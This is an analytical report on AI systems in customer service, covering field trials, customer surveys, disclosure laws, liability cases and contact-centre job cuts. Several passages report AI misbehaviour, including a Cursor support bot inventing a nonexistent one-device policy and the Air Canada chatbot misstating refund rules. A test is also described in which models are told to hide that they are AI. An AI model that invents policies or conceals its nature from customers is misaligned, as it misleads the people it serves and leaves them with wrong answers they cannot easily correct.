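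That explanation is plausible, but the difference in effort is only about one message, and it is hard to separate from the state of the chat, since an angry customer may leave less room for questions. Pay may matter too. Alibaba multiplied representatives' pay for ordinary chats by a quality coefficient, but the paper mentions only the number of chats when it describes pay for chats suitable for AI. If quality didn't affect pay for those chats, representatives had little reason to spend time repairing them. But this could lower effort in every handover, so it can't explain why emotional ones were worse.

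Chats that representatives took over early had better results, but the representatives chose which chats to take over and may have picked ones they thought they could save. This supports stepping in early, but it doesn't show how much a firm would gain by requiring all representatives to do so.

Software could also detect trouble sooner, though frustration is hard to judge. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a system that talks to distressed customers and decides who should help them. In tests on mostly invented cases, more than 90% of its handovers were correct, and it made more than 90% of the handovers it should have made. But automated ratings of frustration and empathy agreed with human ratings only about 60% of the time, against 76% to 92% for more objective criteria.

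A firm could instead give some representatives the sole job of supervising the system. They would probably notice problems sooner, but Wang and colleagues warn that these representatives might lose touch with ordinary customer problems and wear themselves out, because they would spend the day dealing with people the software had already annoyed.

### Why the other chats improved

Representatives who supervised the system also did slightly better in the chats they handled themselves. Those chats were 1.8% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.091. Wang and colleagues attribute this to representatives dividing their attention less. Representatives had about three chats open at once, and they had less switching to do when the system was answering one of them. In their own chats, supervising representatives switched away slightly less often and spent about six seconds less on other work.

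The explanation accounts for the direction of the change better than its size. A representative handled roughly 45 chats a day, and only two or three were suitable for the system, so the AI freed at most a few minutes a day, or about six seconds per chat. A gain of 0.091 seems large for so little time, since it is more than twice what the assist tool achieved on average. The hour-by-hour analysis gives a smaller gain of 0.058. The effect is probably real but modest, and it might grow if the system took on a larger share of the work.

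### What newer systems do

Alibaba built the system in May 2024 and gave it to all its representatives on 1 September, the day after the trial ended. Language models have improved a great deal on customer service benchmarks since then. Newer field tests report better results, but most compare a new system with an older bot rather than with people.

In one of the most recent tests, Stoianov and colleagues randomly assigned T-Tech customers to a new system for its referral programme or the old scripted bot. The test ran for eight days and covered about 17,700 conversations with the new system and 17,600 with the old bot. The new system closed many more conversations without a person, and representatives spent 30% less time per customer. Within five days, 39.8% of customers using the new system came back, compared with 42.7% of those using the old bot. The gap was larger at 48 hours, so the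 new system only delayed some customers' return.

T-Tech's customers weren't happier, however. Their average rating was 4.38 with the new system and 4.45 with the old bot, a difference that could be due to chance. In the weeks after the launch, the system closed 84% to 88% of conversations, more than in the test, but the average rating was about 4.1 and reviewers found errors in 12% of consultations, up from 9%. The mix of customers may have changed, so these figures don't prove that quality fell. But a firm that tracked only closures would have missed the lower ratings and higher error rate.

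T-Tech also tried a version trained to answer more like its human staff. A judge model rated this version's answers above the final system's in about three-quarters of offline comparisons, excluding ties. But with real customers, the human-like version closed 78.6% of conversations, compared with 84.4% for the final system.

Nubank's results are more useful for comparing AI with people, because the bank also asks customers to score its human specialists. Gupta and colleagues report a net promoter score, which customers give straight after a contact, for five autonomous systems:

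| Subject | Gain over the earlier system | Gap to human specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Card management | +38.3 points | −1.1 points |
| Product explanations | +12.3 points | −6.2 points |
| Credit limits | +4.5 points | −7.1 points |
| Card delivery | +37 points | −10 points |
| Overdue debt | +40 points | −23.6 points |

People still scored higher than the AI on every subject. The gap was by far the largest on overdue debt, where customers are likely to be anxious and the numbers are complicated. The gains were measured in randomised tests, but the gaps between people and AI were not. Nubank's systems answer first and pass on what they can't handle, so the specialists get harder cases and more annoyed customers. If both served the same customers, the specialists' lead would probably be larger.

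Both studies come from firms that tested their own systems, and T-Tech used its own staff to check for errors. The studies' evidence is still better than a resolution rate alone, because they also report repeat contacts, ratings or human reviews.

The rate at which software offers a handover can also be misleading. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a small randomised test of a conversational assistant in March 2026, with about 1,300 users in each group. The new version offered to connect the user to a person in 2.5% of its replies, compared with 9.6% for the old version. The share of users who reached a person hardly changed, at 8.2% compared with 8.6%. The old version had apparently been offering a handover to many users who didn't want one. The change in self-service was too uncertain to show an improvement.

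Evidence from real phone calls is older. Wang and colleagues cite a field experiment from 2023 in which a voice system reduced complaints in some cases, but customers asked for a person more often when it failed to recognise what they said. Speech recognition has improved since, so the size of that problem has probably changed, though callers still have reason to ask for a person when the software misunderstands them.

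### Whether customers accept it

More customers say they would use a chatbot than actually use one. The advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. Of these, 49% said they would have used a chatbot if the company had provided one, but only 7% had used one in their latest contact. This is partly because some companies don't offer a chatbot. Past experience also matters, since only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

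In the same survey, 50% said that generative AI makes customer service easier, and Gartner found that 87% considered it essential to be able to reach a person. Among those unwilling to use AI, the most common answer to what might change their minds was being able to switch to a person. People can like getting a quick answer about a parcel and still want to talk to a person when the answer is wrong.

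Surveys by or for vendors show a similar pattern. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 American adults commissioned by Parloa, which sells autonomous systems. More than half said they had tried to get round a chatbot, and 44% of those had shouted "human" or "person" on the phone. Only 13.6% trusted AI with complex requests, yet 85% said they were likely to accept a system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Parloa benefits if firms worry about bad bots, because it sells bots it says are better.

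Metrigy asked 1,000 North American consumers about AI on the phone, and the voice-AI company Oriserve reports the results in *59% of Consumers Will Trust an AI Voice Agent*. If they knew a person was available, 59% would let the AI try to help. Another 30% would ask for a person at once, and 11% would hang up.

Customers' behaviour looks less dramatic than their stated intentions. In T-Tech's test, customers asked for a representative in 11.7% of conversations with the new system and 11.8% with the old bot. Chat customers in a referral programme are a different group from American phone callers, so these figures don't contradict Metrigy's 30%. But customers asked for a person about as often even though the new system was much better, which suggests that some will want one however good the software becomes.

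### Telling customers that it is AI

Telling customers that they are talking to a machine can sharply reduce sales. Xueming Luo and colleagues reported in 2019 that chatbots making scripted sales calls for a financial company sold as much as skilled workers when customers didn't know they were talking to a machine. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. The result may not apply to customer service today, because the technology is now old and the calls were unsolicited. A customer who wants a refund has more reason to stay on the line than someone receiving a sales call.

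Labelling a text chatbot as AI may add little because people already know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot tried to persuade people. Of the participants who saw no label, 98% correctly said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. A statement that the chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive, although a fifth of those who saw the statement didn't remember it. The experiment wasn't about customer service, but firms use service chats to talk people out of cancelling subscriptions. Telling those customers the chatbot's purpose may help them more than telling them it is an AI.

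Customers can also mistake a person for a machine, as some did at the meal delivery company that the Harvard Business School AI Institute described. If a firm labels its software clearly, customers have more reason to believe that its staff are human.

Customers who are unsure whether they are talking to an AI can ask, but the answer depends on the system. Summerfield (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, argues in *Disclosure By Design* that a model should say it is an AI whenever a user directly asks. Tests found that how often current systems did so varied significantly between providers and between text and speech. *RealityTest* (2026) tests the same behaviour in settings that include a bank's customer service line, where a customer asks about an unfamiliar charge. The model's instructions either don't mention identity, tell it to stay in character, or forbid it to say that it is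 AI. A firm can write any of these instructions, so whether a model discloses that it is an AI is partly the firm's choice.

### Customers who bring their own AI

Many customers now ask another company's AI before they contact the firm. Gartner found that in their latest service contact, customers were about three times as likely to use an outside tool such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot as the company's own chatbot. The company's chatbot was used by 7% of customers, so about a fifth used an outside tool. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not changed measurably since 2022.

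Sandle (2026) gives a higher figure in *Q&A*, reporting that more than half of consumers use AI for customer service queries. Both figures can be right, because Gartner counted only the latest contact and a person may use AI for some problems and not others.

Outside AI tools such as ChatGPT compete more with search engines than with a firm's representatives. In a survey of 5,801 customers in early 2025, Gartner (2025) found that 51% of service enquiries already started on platforms such as Google, YouTube and ChatGPT. These tools can explain how to reset a router, but customers still have to contact the company for a refund or for help that requires access to their account. If general tools answer more of the simple questions, a firm's own chatbot will receive fewer of the contacts it handles best.

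Customers also use AI to write to companies. Couch-Friedman (2026), a consumer advocate who mediates disputes between travellers and companies, warns in *Using AI to write complaint letters?* that these letters often go wrong. AI makes a long complaint easy to write, and if it cites a rule that doesn't apply, someone at the company has to work that out. Gartner found that 58% of customers who use generative AI have had it complete a task for them, such as booking an appointment or placing an order. Contact centres' software may therefore increasingly handle requests from other companies' software, under rules and tests designed for human customers.

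### Wrong answers and who pays for them

A firm is normally responsible for wrong answers from its autonomous system. In the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible in February 2024 for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after the trip.

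Air Canada refused to pay and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The sum was small and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but the case is now cited elsewhere. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), lawyers at a South African firm, begin with it in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, where they discuss whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot says. The conversation with Moffatt took place in November 2022, so the software was probably not a modern language model, but the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on how a chatbot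 writes its answers.

Language models add the risk that the software invents a policy. In April 2025, users of the code editor Cursor were being logged out when they switched between computers. A support bot that signed its emails "Sam" told one of them that a new policy limited each subscription to one device, but no such policy existed. The story spread online, and some users cancelled their subscriptions before the company apologised and promised to label AI replies.

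A German court has since rejected a similar defence outside customer service. On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable because AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to *You can't blame the AI*, by the technology consultant Heaton (2026), Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court called the summaries Google's "own statements". A firm that puts "AI can make mistakes" under its chat window should not expect the notice to protect it, although courts in other countries may rule differently.

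PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when a chatbot invents an answer that sounds like policy. Probably only a small share of cases reach court, because most sums are too small to be worth a claim and many customers never learn that the answer was wrong. Webber and Newkirk (2026) note in *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers* that AI errors are often hard to detect without independent verification.

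At T-Tech, reviewers found a critical error in 0.7% of the conversation segments they checked, well under the company's limit of 5%. If the same rate applied to all the conversations in its eight-day test, roughly 120 customers received seriously wrong advice. The older bot made more errors in general, and people make them too, so this isn't a reason to remove the software. But a busy firm should expect wrong answers every day and needs a way for customers to get them corrected.

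### Rules on disclosure and access to a person

Laws now address whether customers must be told that they are dealing with software and, separately, whether they can insist on a person.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are interacting with AI. This doesn't apply where it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances. A text window called "virtual assistant" might well qualify for this exception, but a natural-sounding voice on the phone would be much less likely to. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the higher limit applies to large companies. Article 50 doesn't give customers a right to a human representative.

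Spain's customer service law, passed in December 2025, applies to large companies and to providers of essential services such as energy, telecoms and banking. They may not rely on automated systems alone, and a customer who reaches one can ask for a person. Companies must also answer most phone requests for a person within three minutes on average. The law gave them a year to adapt, until the end of December 2026.

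The late handovers in Alibaba's trial suggest that how much such a right helps depends on when customers can use it. A firm could comply with a rule on access and still lose its customers' goodwill if it mentions the option only once they are angry.

In the United States, the proposed Keep Call Centers in America Bill would address both questions. It would require companies to disclose the use of AI in customer service contacts and, on request, to transfer customers to a person in the United States. The bill aims as much to keep jobs in the country as to protect customers. Some states already have narrower rules on disclosure. California bans bots that conceal what they are in order to sell something, Utah requires businesses to disclose AI when a customer clearly asks, and Maine requires a notice where a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human.

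## What firms have done with costs and staffing

If customers can insist on a person, as Spanish law now allows, a firm has to keep some representatives however good its software is. The software can still save money if it handles enough contacts without a person. The number needed depends on what the vendor charges, what a representative costs, and how much longer a contact takes when a person has to take over partway through.

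### When an autonomous system saves money

Some vendors charge only for the contacts their software resolves. The firm's average cost per contact is then:

r·p + (1 − r)·h·(1 + e)

Here r is the share of contacts the software resolves, p is the price per resolution, and h is the cost of a contact that a person handles from the start. The last term, e, is the extra time a person spends on a contact that the software has tried and failed to resolve. Without the software every contact costs h, so the firm saves money when:

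r·(h − p) > (1 − r)·h·e

Suppose a contact handled by a person costs $5, the software vendor charges $1 for each contact the software resolves, and a contact handed over to staff takes them 20% longer. Handling 100 contacts with staff alone would cost $500. If the software resolves 20 of them, the firm pays the vendor $20 and spends $6 on each of the other 80, which also comes to $500. The software therefore has to resolve more than 20% of contacts to save money. If handed-over contacts take 40% longer, it has to resolve more than a third.

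Large savings require much higher resolution rates. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcer, has said that AI agents could cut support costs by 25% to 50%, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. In the $5 example with 20% extra time, savings of that size would require a resolution rate of 45% to 70%.

Intercom, a customer service software company, began charging $0.99 per resolution for its autonomous system in 2023. Gartner expects the cost per resolution for generative AI to pass $3 by 2030, more than many offshore representatives who serve consumers cost today, according to the Human Resources Director article *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026). Prices can rise even as computing gets cheaper if vendors stop selling below cost or the systems take on longer cases.

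The cost of a human contact varies much more. Gartner estimated in 2019 that a contact by phone, chat or email cost a firm $8.01 on average, and wages have risen since. Offshore contacts are far cheaper. A Philippine representative who earns $435 a month, the top of the range in Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment, makes about $2.72 an hour, or 36 cents for an eight-minute chat. The client also pays for idle time, supervisors, offices and the outsourcer's profit, but even if these brought the total to three times the wage, the chat would cost $1.09.

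For the extra time, the only good field figures come from Alibaba's trial, where the three kinds of handover made chats about 23% longer on average. With that figure, the break-even points are:

| Cost of a human contact | Price per resolution | Share the software must resolve |
|---|---|---|
| $8.01 (Gartner's 2019 average) | $0.99 | 21% |
| $8.01 | $3 | 27% |
| $3 (a costlier offshore contact) | $0.99 | 26% |
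| $1.09 (a short offshore chat) | $0.99 | 71% |
| $1.09 | $3 | Never saves money |

Mediocre software can save money for a firm that answers its customers from Ohio, but even good software may not for one that has already moved its simplest chats to Manila, where labour is cheaper. This casts doubt on the common forecast that AI will hit offshore centres first, even though their work is the easiest to automate.

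The 23% is probably too high for this purpose, because it measures the customer's whole chat, including the part with the software, and the firm pays a person only for the rest. But Alibaba's representatives gave some attention to supervising the system, which the figure doesn't count.

The break-even point also depends on how the vendor charges. Salesforce launched Agentforce in October 2024 at $2 per conversation, whether or not the software solved the problem. If a human contact costs $8.01, a firm paying this way would need the software to resolve 39% of conversations to break even, compared with 23% if it paid $2 only for each resolution.

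### What the formula leaves out

On the figures in the first row of the table, every 100 contacts would cost $675 instead of $801, a saving of $126, if the software resolved 35% of them. Alibaba's system finished chats alone at that rate.

A firm first has to recover the cost of connecting the software to its records and rewriting its help articles. If this cost $500,000, the firm would need about 400,000 contacts to recover it.

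Repeat contacts also reduce the saving. If seven of the 35 "resolved" customers come back to a representative who would have solved their problem the first time, the firm spends another $69 on them, which is over half the saving. Lost customers are harder to see and can cost more. If one customer in 500 leaves because of a bad experience with the software, and would have brought in $300 of future profit, the firm loses another $60 per 100 contacts, and the two losses together cancel the saving.

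The seven returning customers and the one who leaves are invented, and a good system might cause neither problem. But a firm can see the savings within a month from the vendor's invoice and the payroll, while these losses may never appear in the contact centre's budget. A manager whose job is to cut that budget can therefore honestly report a saving even if the firm as a whole has not saved money.

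### Klarna and Salesforce

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant it had built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. The company said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time representatives. It also said that customers resolved their enquiries in under two minutes instead of 11, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

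These are all the company's own figures. The 700 is an estimate of workload, not a count of people who lost their jobs. The fall from 11 minutes to two doesn't show that the software solves the same problem five times as fast, because human agents were presumably left with the harder chats.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight, that quality had suffered, and that it would hire people again so that customers could always reach a person. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, lists Klarna among the companies that rehired staff after replacing them with AI. The retreat from AI that many commentators saw in this was small. The hiring began as a pilot with remote workers on flexible hours, and in November 2025 Klarna reported that its assistant was doing the work of 853 people,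 more than before, and had saved $60 million.

Salesforce both uses and sells autonomous systems. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had cut the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed "less heads". That summer he had played down the idea that AI was causing large layoffs. The company later said that it had moved hundreds of people into sales and other departments and had stopped replacing support engineers who left, so dismissals did not account for all of the roughly 4,000 lost posts.

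In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Salesforce executives had become less confident in language models and were relying more on fixed rules for steps that must happen every time. One customer, the home security company Vivint, had found that the software sometimes failed to send a satisfaction survey after a contact, despite instructions to do so. Salesforce did not restore the support jobs when it made this change.

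### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, launched a generative AI chatbot in November 2024, when it had about 2,400 contact-centre staff. In July 2025 it announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs because a new "voice bot" was answering calls. It reversed the decision, and a year later cut many more jobs elsewhere.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) said its bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. The Finance Sector Union, which represents the bank's staff, disputed this in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, saying that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

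The cut of 45 jobs looks too large even if the bot did reduce calls by 2,000 a week, as the bank said. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week supply 1,710 hours, so each call would have had to take about 51 minutes of paid time to justify the cut. Microsoft, which worked with the bank to build its new system, puts the contact centre's volume at 50,000 calls a day, so the reduction was under 1%. Ordinary variation in demand could easily hide a change that small. Perhaps the bank cut the jobs because it expected the bot to take many more calls later.

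In August 2025 the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts. It told Information Age that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The 45 workers could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or take redundancy.

Commonwealth Bank's chat system continued to improve. Microsoft reports that the system resolved about 84.6% of self-service messaging contacts in May 2026, and in August the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, put the share at 86% in its *Full Year Results Briefing* (2026). These figures exclude phone calls and, without a rate of repeat contacts, may include customers who gave up.

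By July 2026 Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) had cut hundreds of contractor jobs at Nutun, an outsourcer in Johannesburg whose staff answered its customer chats. People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands* reports that workers saw AI gradually take over the chats as the bank reduced the contract, and that one insider estimated the saving at tens of millions a year. Over the same months the bank hired more than 140 people for its Australian contact centres.

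Two differences between the episodes probably explain their outcomes. The bank dismissed its own phone staff in 2025 soon after it introduced the bot, but when it reduced chat work in 2026, its software had been running there for more than a year. Nutun's workers were also easier to cut. According to People Matters, contractors generally fall outside the consultation and redundancy duties in Australian employment law, whereas the 45 employees had a union that took their case to a tribunal. A firm's own headcount can therefore rise while AI removes jobs at its supplier.

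The bank had apparently not recovered its spending on AI by the middle of 2026, since Comyn told investors that he expected gross benefits to exceed investment in the following financial year. The spending and benefits cover all the bank's AI, not only customer service. The bank's costs rose by 5.6% in the year to June 2026, partly because of technology spending.

### Microsoft, Uber and Hyatt

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that AI had begun to eliminate call-centre jobs on a large scale, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI's Decimation of Call Center Jobs Has Begun*. An unnamed insider said Microsoft had cut its customer service workforce, including contractors, by about 10,000 over several years, to 40,000. In April Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's sales and service operations, had said AI was saving about $750 million a year in customer service. A year earlier he had put the saving at more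 than $500 million, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Lays Off Staff as Savings From AI Top $500 Million*.

Microsoft's figure of $750 million in savings, divided by 10,000 jobs, comes to $75,000 per job. That is too much for a workforce that includes many contractors, some of them probably in low-wage countries. The figure must include something else, perhaps the cost of people Microsoft would have hired as its customer numbers grew. Avoiding those hires would be a real saving, but its size depends on the company's guess about how many people it would otherwise have hired. Microsoft also sells the software, so it benefits from reporting a large figure.

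Uber cut 10% of the jobs in its customer support division in July 2026. According to Carey (2026), in *AI Is No Longer Just Assisting Agents*, a spokesperson cited simpler operations, more work in person and, last, AI. IANS's *Uber trims 10 pc of customer service staff amid AI efficiency push* (2026) adds that Uber told remote staff in the division to move to hub offices. The job cuts were the first that Uber had linked to its AI strategy.

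Megha Yethadka, who runs the division, wrote in an internal memo that Uber could not scale new technology "on top of fragmented processes". This suggests that the company reorganised so that it could use more AI. It is weaker evidence that AI was already doing the work of the people who left.

Hyatt is the weakest case in Bloomberg's report. The hotel company cut 30% of its in-house support staff for the Americas in 2025, but a spokesperson said the decision had nothing to do with AI. Hyatt is automating booking changes and receipt requests, and the manager in charge of its AI told Bloomberg that lower support costs were "clearly a driver". Carey argues that the effect on workers is the same whatever the company calls it. That may be true, but staff cuts made to outsource work are not evidence of AI's effect on staffing.

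None of these companies has published a randomised comparison like Alibaba's. The job cuts are real, but the share that each company attributes to AI comes from its executives or from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and executives have reasons to overstate or understate it. Fortune (2026) describes chief executives who blame AI for layoffs one month and praise it for creating jobs the next. Investors may like to hear that a cut reflects new technology rather than falling sales, while a bank facing its union would prefer not to mention AI.

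### What service managers report

Surveys show smaller cuts than these cases do. Gartner asked 275 service and support leaders about their staffing, and Gibson (2026), in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*, reports the answers:

| What the leaders reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Moving representatives to other roles within service | 71% |
| A hiring freeze | 45% |
| Moving representatives to other departments | 39% |
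| Fewer representatives because of AI | 21% |
| Forced reductions | 20% |
| Plans to rehire within 18 months | 11% |
| Rehiring after an earlier reduction | 7% |

The 21% of organisations that had cut representatives because of AI cut them by 16.7% on average over 18 months. If the other organisations made no such cuts, the average reduction across the whole group was 3.5%, counting each organisation equally. Many centres lose a larger share of their staff in two months through ordinary turnover.

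Most of the hiring freezes probably apply only to new posts or last a few months. A centre with 40% turnover that stopped hiring altogether would lose about a third of its staff in a year. If 45% of these organisations had done so, many more than 21% should have reported large reductions. The 21% figure may also be low because some leaders don't count a post they left empty as a cut "because of AI".

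Some firms have reversed their cuts. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, told Gibson that organisations get into trouble when they cut staff because they expect AI to do the work, and it then can't handle the volume or complexity. Commonwealth Bank made this mistake with its phone staff. A firm that does this has to recruit and train again, which can cost up to a third of a year's pay per leaver, and it has lost people who knew the work. Gartner predicts that half the companies that cut service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. The 7% of organisations that have already rehired would be a third of the 21% that made cuts, if they all belong to that group.

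Pressure from executives may explain why firms take the risk. In another Gartner survey, 91% of 321 service leaders said their executives were pressing them to introduce AI in 2026.

AI-related job cuts are rare across the American economy. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports them in 2% of firms, but its wording leaves unclear whether that means 2% of all firms or 2% of firms that use AI. Since only 18% of firms use AI, the first reading implies that about one in nine of those firms has cut jobs because of it, and the second implies that fewer than 0.4% of all firms have. These figures are not specific to customer service, and they count each firm equally regardless of size.

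In the same paper, firms that use AI in many functions, or invest in building it into their operations, are more likely to report job cuts. Once the researchers account for this, firms whose staff use AI for individual tasks are no more likely to cut jobs than others. One would expect this if autonomous systems replace people and assist tools mostly don't, but this is a correlation, and firms planning cuts may invest more in AI.

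### How many representatives are left

Revelio Labs, a company that estimates employment largely from online career profiles, calculates that there were 5.3% fewer call-centre workers worldwide in 2026 than at the peak in December 2023. Of its 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show employment lower than a year earlier. The decline began in high-income countries, and the latest quarter's fall was the steepest.

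By contrast, the Philippine industry's trade association expects outsourcing employment there to keep growing, from 1.9 million in 2025 to 1.96 million by the end of 2026. Both sets of figures can be right, because the Philippines may be taking work from other countries while the world total shrinks. Career profiles may also be a poor guide to a workforce in which many people are young and change jobs often, although Revelio adjusts for gaps in coverage.

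Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, draws a much stronger conclusion from the Philippine growth. He argues that AI makes call-centre work cheaper, so companies buy more of it (Nusca, 2026, *The relationship between AI and customer service call centers might surprise you*). Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

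Lower costs per contact could lead to enough extra contacts to preserve jobs, but the increase would have to be large. If an assist tool reduces the work per contact by 12%, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated for the software company, the number of contacts has to rise by 14% to keep everyone employed. If an autonomous system resolves 40% of contacts, the total has to rise by 67%. People contact their bank when something is wrong, and lowering the bank's cost per call doesn't create more problems. Shorter queues might lead some customers to report faults they now put up with, but probably not enough to raise contacts by 67%.

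Slok's data don't show that this has happened. He compares 2016 with 2025, and for most of that period contact centres had no generative AI that could have made the work cheaper. His figure of about 2 million call-centre workers is close to the association's total for the whole outsourcing industry, which includes IT and back-office staff. He also points to falling unemployment in the Philippines and India. But outsourcing employs about 4% of Filipino workers, so losing one outsourcing job in 20 would raise national unemployment by only about 0.2 percentage points. The fall he cites started from 9% in 2021, during the pandemic.

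The Philippine industry has become less optimistic. In 2022 it aimed for 2.5 million jobs by 2028, and Human Resources Director reports that it now expects between 1.85 million and 2.14 million. The low end of that range is below current employment. Jack Madrid, who heads the trade association, blamed AI, changes in what clients buy, and competition from other countries.

Two well-known studies of individual workers reach different conclusions about AI and jobs. One, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. In August 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. They revised the figure to 16% that November. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs.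 The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

In 2023 and 2024, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support, about their use of chatbots. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers and workplaces that used chatbots did no better or worse on these measures than others. In a later version of the study, the researchers ruled out average effects larger than about 2% two years after ChatGPT appeared.

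The Danish and American studies conflict less than they appear to. The Danish study measures what happens when employees use chatbots in their own work, which resembles using an assist tool. It covers a period when few firms had autonomous systems, and an average over all ages can hide a fall among beginners. The American study would show the effect if a firm stopped hiring. Many contact centre workers leave every year, so a firm that wants fewer staff can hire fewer beginners, which would affect young people first.

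### AI, offshoring and the end of the pandemic boom

The number of American customer service representatives began falling too early for generative AI to be the main cause at first. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures imply that it fell by around 5% between May 2023 and May 2024, about as fast as in the following year. Klarna announced its assistant only in February 2024, Alibaba built its system that May, and Commonwealth Bank's chatbot followed in November. Because the bureau combines several years of survey responses in each estimate, some of the loss it shows for 2023 probably happened earlier.

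Firms hired many people during the pandemic to deal with online orders, cancelled flights and closed branches, and later needed fewer of them. Customers also got used to apps. A commenter in one online discussion described many offshore representatives as a voice interface to the company's website for people who don't like websites. As the number of such customers falls, so does the work, whether or not firms use language models.

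Offshoring could explain why employment falls in the United States and rises in the Philippines. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compares exposed and less exposed young workers within the same firm, so it can rule out a general slump at that firm, but not offshoring. A company that moves its entry-level support jobs to Manila and keeps its other young staff would look the same in its data as one that had replaced those jobs with AI.

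If Revelio is right that the world total has fallen, though, offshoring can't explain it. Weak demand for office workers in general can't easily explain it either. Revelio finds that call-centre employment in middle-income countries tracked other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while the other jobs kept growing. This is the best evidence that something specific to contact centres has changed. AI is the obvious candidate, although better apps and cheaper phone menus would produce the same pattern.

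AI has therefore probably caused a small but growing share of the job losses so far. The cuts at Nutun and Microsoft are more recent than most of the statistics, and the steepest fall in Revelio's series is the most recent one.

Forecasts differ too widely to offer much guidance. Cavell, an analyst firm, expects the number of representatives worldwide to rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, and estimates that there would have been another 1.9 million without automation. Ashish Nagar, who runs a customer service software company, told Carey that he expects a fall of 10% to 30% over five to ten years. Carrier Management (2025) mentions predictions that between a few per cent and half of all call-centre jobs will disappear within a decade. Forrester, another analyst firm, estimates that AI will affect nearly half of customer service roles by 2030, though affected roles may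 not disappear. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that customer support jobs would be "totally, totally gone". By May 2026 he was "delighted to be wrong" about how fast AI would displace jobs.

### The contacts that remain

When software takes the easy contacts, the representatives who remain have less work in total but harder work on average. Suppose a centre receives 60 easy contacts of five minutes each and 40 hard ones of 15 minutes, and the software resolves 45 of the easy ones:

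| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy contacts for representatives | 60 | 15 |
| Hard contacts for representatives | 40 | 40 |
| Minutes of work | 900 | 675 |
| Average handle time | 9 minutes | 12.3 minutes |

The software has resolved 45% of contacts but removed only 25% of the work. A manager who cuts staff by 45% will leave the centre badly understaffed, and this mistake may be the most common reason firms rehire.

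The cost formula has the same error, because it values every contact at the average. If the 900 minutes cost $500, the formula gives a saving of $5 for each of the 45 contacts, or $225. But these contacts were short, and answering them took only $125 worth of time. After paying the vendor $45, the firm has saved $80, not $180, before counting any extra time on handovers.

Average handle time rises by more than a third although no representative has become slower. If the firm keeps its old target of nine minutes, representatives will miss it or rush the customers whose problems need the most time. Paying representatives by chats per hour creates the same problem. A firm that introduces an autonomous system therefore needs to reset its targets, or at least measure handle time separately for each kind of enquiry.

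Training also gets harder. New representatives used to start with simple questions about parcels and passwords, then move on to disputed charges once they knew the systems. Software now answers the simple questions, so new representatives can't practise on them and may need longer training before their first live contact. Firms may also have to pay more to attract people who can do the difficult work. Whitehead (2026), in *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer*, reports that managers in South Africa's outsourcing industry already see staff left with harder problems that take longer.

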